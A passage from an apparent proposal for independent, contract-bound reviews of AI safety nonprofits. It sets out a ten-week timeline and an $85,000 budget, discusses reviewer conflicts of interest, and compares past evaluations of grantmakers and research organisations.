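4. **Weeks 2 to 7:** The nonprofit nominates three papers and the host draws three more at random. Two academics report on each. Meanwhile the lead reviewer compares the work promised in the grant proposal with the work delivered, and an interviewer talks to former staff and to people who have used the research.
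5. **Weeks 8 and 9:** The nonprofit corrects factual errors and may ask for confidential details to come out. The host decides, and marks each cut.
6. **Week 10:** The host publishes the review with the nonprofit's reply.

The funder loses control in week 0, when it signs the contract and pays. Nobody knows the result yet, so nobody has a reason to suppress it. If the funder waited until it had read a draft, it could suppress bad reviews, and readers would be right to discount the good ones. The funder still decides whether to renew the grant, but people who had read the same report would see its decision.

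| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lead reviewer from outside the field, 30 days at $1,000 | $30,000 |
| AI safety researcher, 15 days at $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Interviewer, 8 days at $750 | $6,000 |
| Twelve academic reports at $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Host's administration, conflict checks and rulings on cuts | $10,000 |
| Total | $85,000 |

That is 1.7 percent of the nonprofit's yearly budget, plus perhaps two weeks of its staff's time. Ten such reviews a year would cost Coefficient Giving $850,000, less than a tenth of a percent of its expected AI safety commitments for 2026.

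The AI safety researcher is the hardest reviewer to find, because most candidates have taken money from Coefficient Giving or hope to. Someone from a government institute would have fewer ties to the funder but might have a friend at the nonprofit. Such ties matter less here than in a grant decision, because this reviewer is one of several and has no vote on the money. The researcher would assess how valuable the nonprofit's work is under each of two or three views about where AI is heading, so readers could use the assessment that matches their own view.

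The review could report that the nonprofit delivered four of the six projects it promised, that two of the six papers contain serious errors, and that its former staff would work there again. It could not measure how much the nonprofit had reduced the risk from AI. A badly run review could also do harm, since a small organization might lose other donors over a reviewer's mistake. The nonprofit's right of reply and the check for factual errors reduce that danger. A budget of $5 million is also large enough that the review would judge an institution rather than one researcher.

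### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | Who pays | Who picks the subjects | Access | Expertise | Publishes without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Apparently himself | Himself | Public papers, emailed questions | Investment analyst, not a specialist | Yes, after showing drafts |
| Sempere on LTFF grants, 2021 | Unclear | Himself, at a colleague's suggestion | Web searches, a few replies | Generalist | Totals and two examples only |
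| Townsend on Longview's fund, 2023 | Giving What We Can | Giving What We Can, after a survey | Some internal documents | Generalists, some grantmaking experience | Yes, within confidentiality agreements |
| Nottingham, 2025 | Unclear | Herself | Public websites | Generalist, 20 hours | Yes |
| Longview's advice to donors | Partly Open Philanthropy | Longview | Private information | Specialists | Clients see the advice, the public doesn't |
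| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | Unclear | Applicants put themselves forward | Applications | Open to outside reviewers | Applicants accept review by applying |
| Review of a $5 million nonprofit (proposed) | Funder, in advance | Lottery | Internal documents and interviews | Academics, one specialist, one outsider | Yes, by contract |
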